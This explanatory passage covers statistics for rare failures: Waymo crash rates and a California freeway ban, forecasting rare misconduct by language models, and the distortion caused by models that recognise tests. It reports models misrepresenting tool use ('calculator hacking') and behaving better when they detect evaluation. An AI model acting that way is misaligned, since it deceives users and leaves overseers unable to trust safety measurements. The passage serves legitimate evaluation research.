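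The institute's results also varied between cities. Crash rates were 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Relative to local drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A random-effects calculation on these three cities gives a prediction interval for a fourth that is too wide to be useful, from almost no crashes to several hundred times the human rate. The upper end is implausible, but 50 million miles in three cities still provide only three observations of how cities differ.

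The freeway ban applied to a much narrower domain. Sataua reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard", after several entered a construction closure. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country but kept its cars running on city streets.

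The crash record could not have predicted this behaviour. Entering a closed road without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, and closures make up very little of the total mileage. Suppose Waymo's cars had met 2,700 closures, mishandled every one, and caused an injury crash in 1% of them. Those 27 more crashes would have lowered the reduction from 82% to 79%. Cars with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so several cars entering one closure provide less independent evidence than several human drivers doing so.

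Despite the incidents, the 82% still stands as a description of the driving that Waymo measured. That record is strong evidence about injury crashes on similar streets with similar software, but weak evidence about freeway construction zones, which the regulator had good reason to treat separately. The record also shows less about deaths than its length suggests. By the rule of three, even 270 million miles without a death would give an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate in the RAND study.

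### Forecasting rare misconduct by language models

Developers of language models want to know how often a model will deceive users or give dangerous instructions once it is in use. If a type of misconduct never appears in 100,000 test conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% for its rate. With a billion conversations a day, that limit would still allow 30,000 cases.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one trial may comply once in 10,000 trials. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If only one query in n has a probability above Q(n), then −ln Q(n) falls by roughly the same factor each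 time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten riskiest test queries and extrapolate to larger n.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third at each of the next two steps, it will be 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour with a probability of 1.7%, or about once in 60 attempts, although no query in a sample of 1,000 came close to that probability.

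Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. Across test samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the queries.

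The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They extrapolate to more queries of the same kind, so they don't cover new domains. The researchers note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

### Predicted and observed rates in 2026

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misconduct with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last reply from users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write its own. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

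OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

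A simple alternative is to assume that each kind of misconduct will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than this assumption did in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it was no better. Developers most need a forecast when rates change substantially, and the simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

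To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which removed any difference between old and new users' requests. Most of the largest errors remained, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how the model's tools worked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This result is encouraging, but it comes from successive models in one product, whose users probably changed little between releases.

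Forecasts were less accurate when the conversations they were based on differed more from the use being predicted. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict rates of AI misconduct. The predicted rates were fairly informative for ordinary chat. For six kinds of misconduct involving tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in the old conversations, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds.

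OpenAI says its method works only for misconduct that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that test items are representative of later use. A language model can break this assumption if it recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Every test item then comes from a different domain than real use.

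Suppose a model recognises 99% of test items as tests and never misbehaves on those, but does misbehave on 1% of all other items. Its failure rate in testing is 0.01%, so a test of 2,000 items has an 82% chance of showing no failures. Testers who see none report a rate below 0.15%. If the model mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.95%, more than six times the reported limit. More items of the same kind would mostly make the testers more confident in a wrong figure.

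The recognition rates in this example are close to measured ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

A model's ability to recognise a test when asked doesn't prove that it behaves differently during tests, but there is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In tests designed to reveal scheming, references to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Such reasoning was also more often judged to affect the model's decisions in conventional alignment tests than in simulated conversations. The size of the effect on misconduct rates is unclear, so testers can't simply correct for it.

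Simulated conversations reduce the problem because they start from real requests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real use. Work with tools is harder to imitate because files and websites change. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code as it was then and past tool responses, a judge could no longer reliably tell simulated work from real work. Even a perfect imitation of past requests would leave out tasks that users will attempt only once a more capable model is available.
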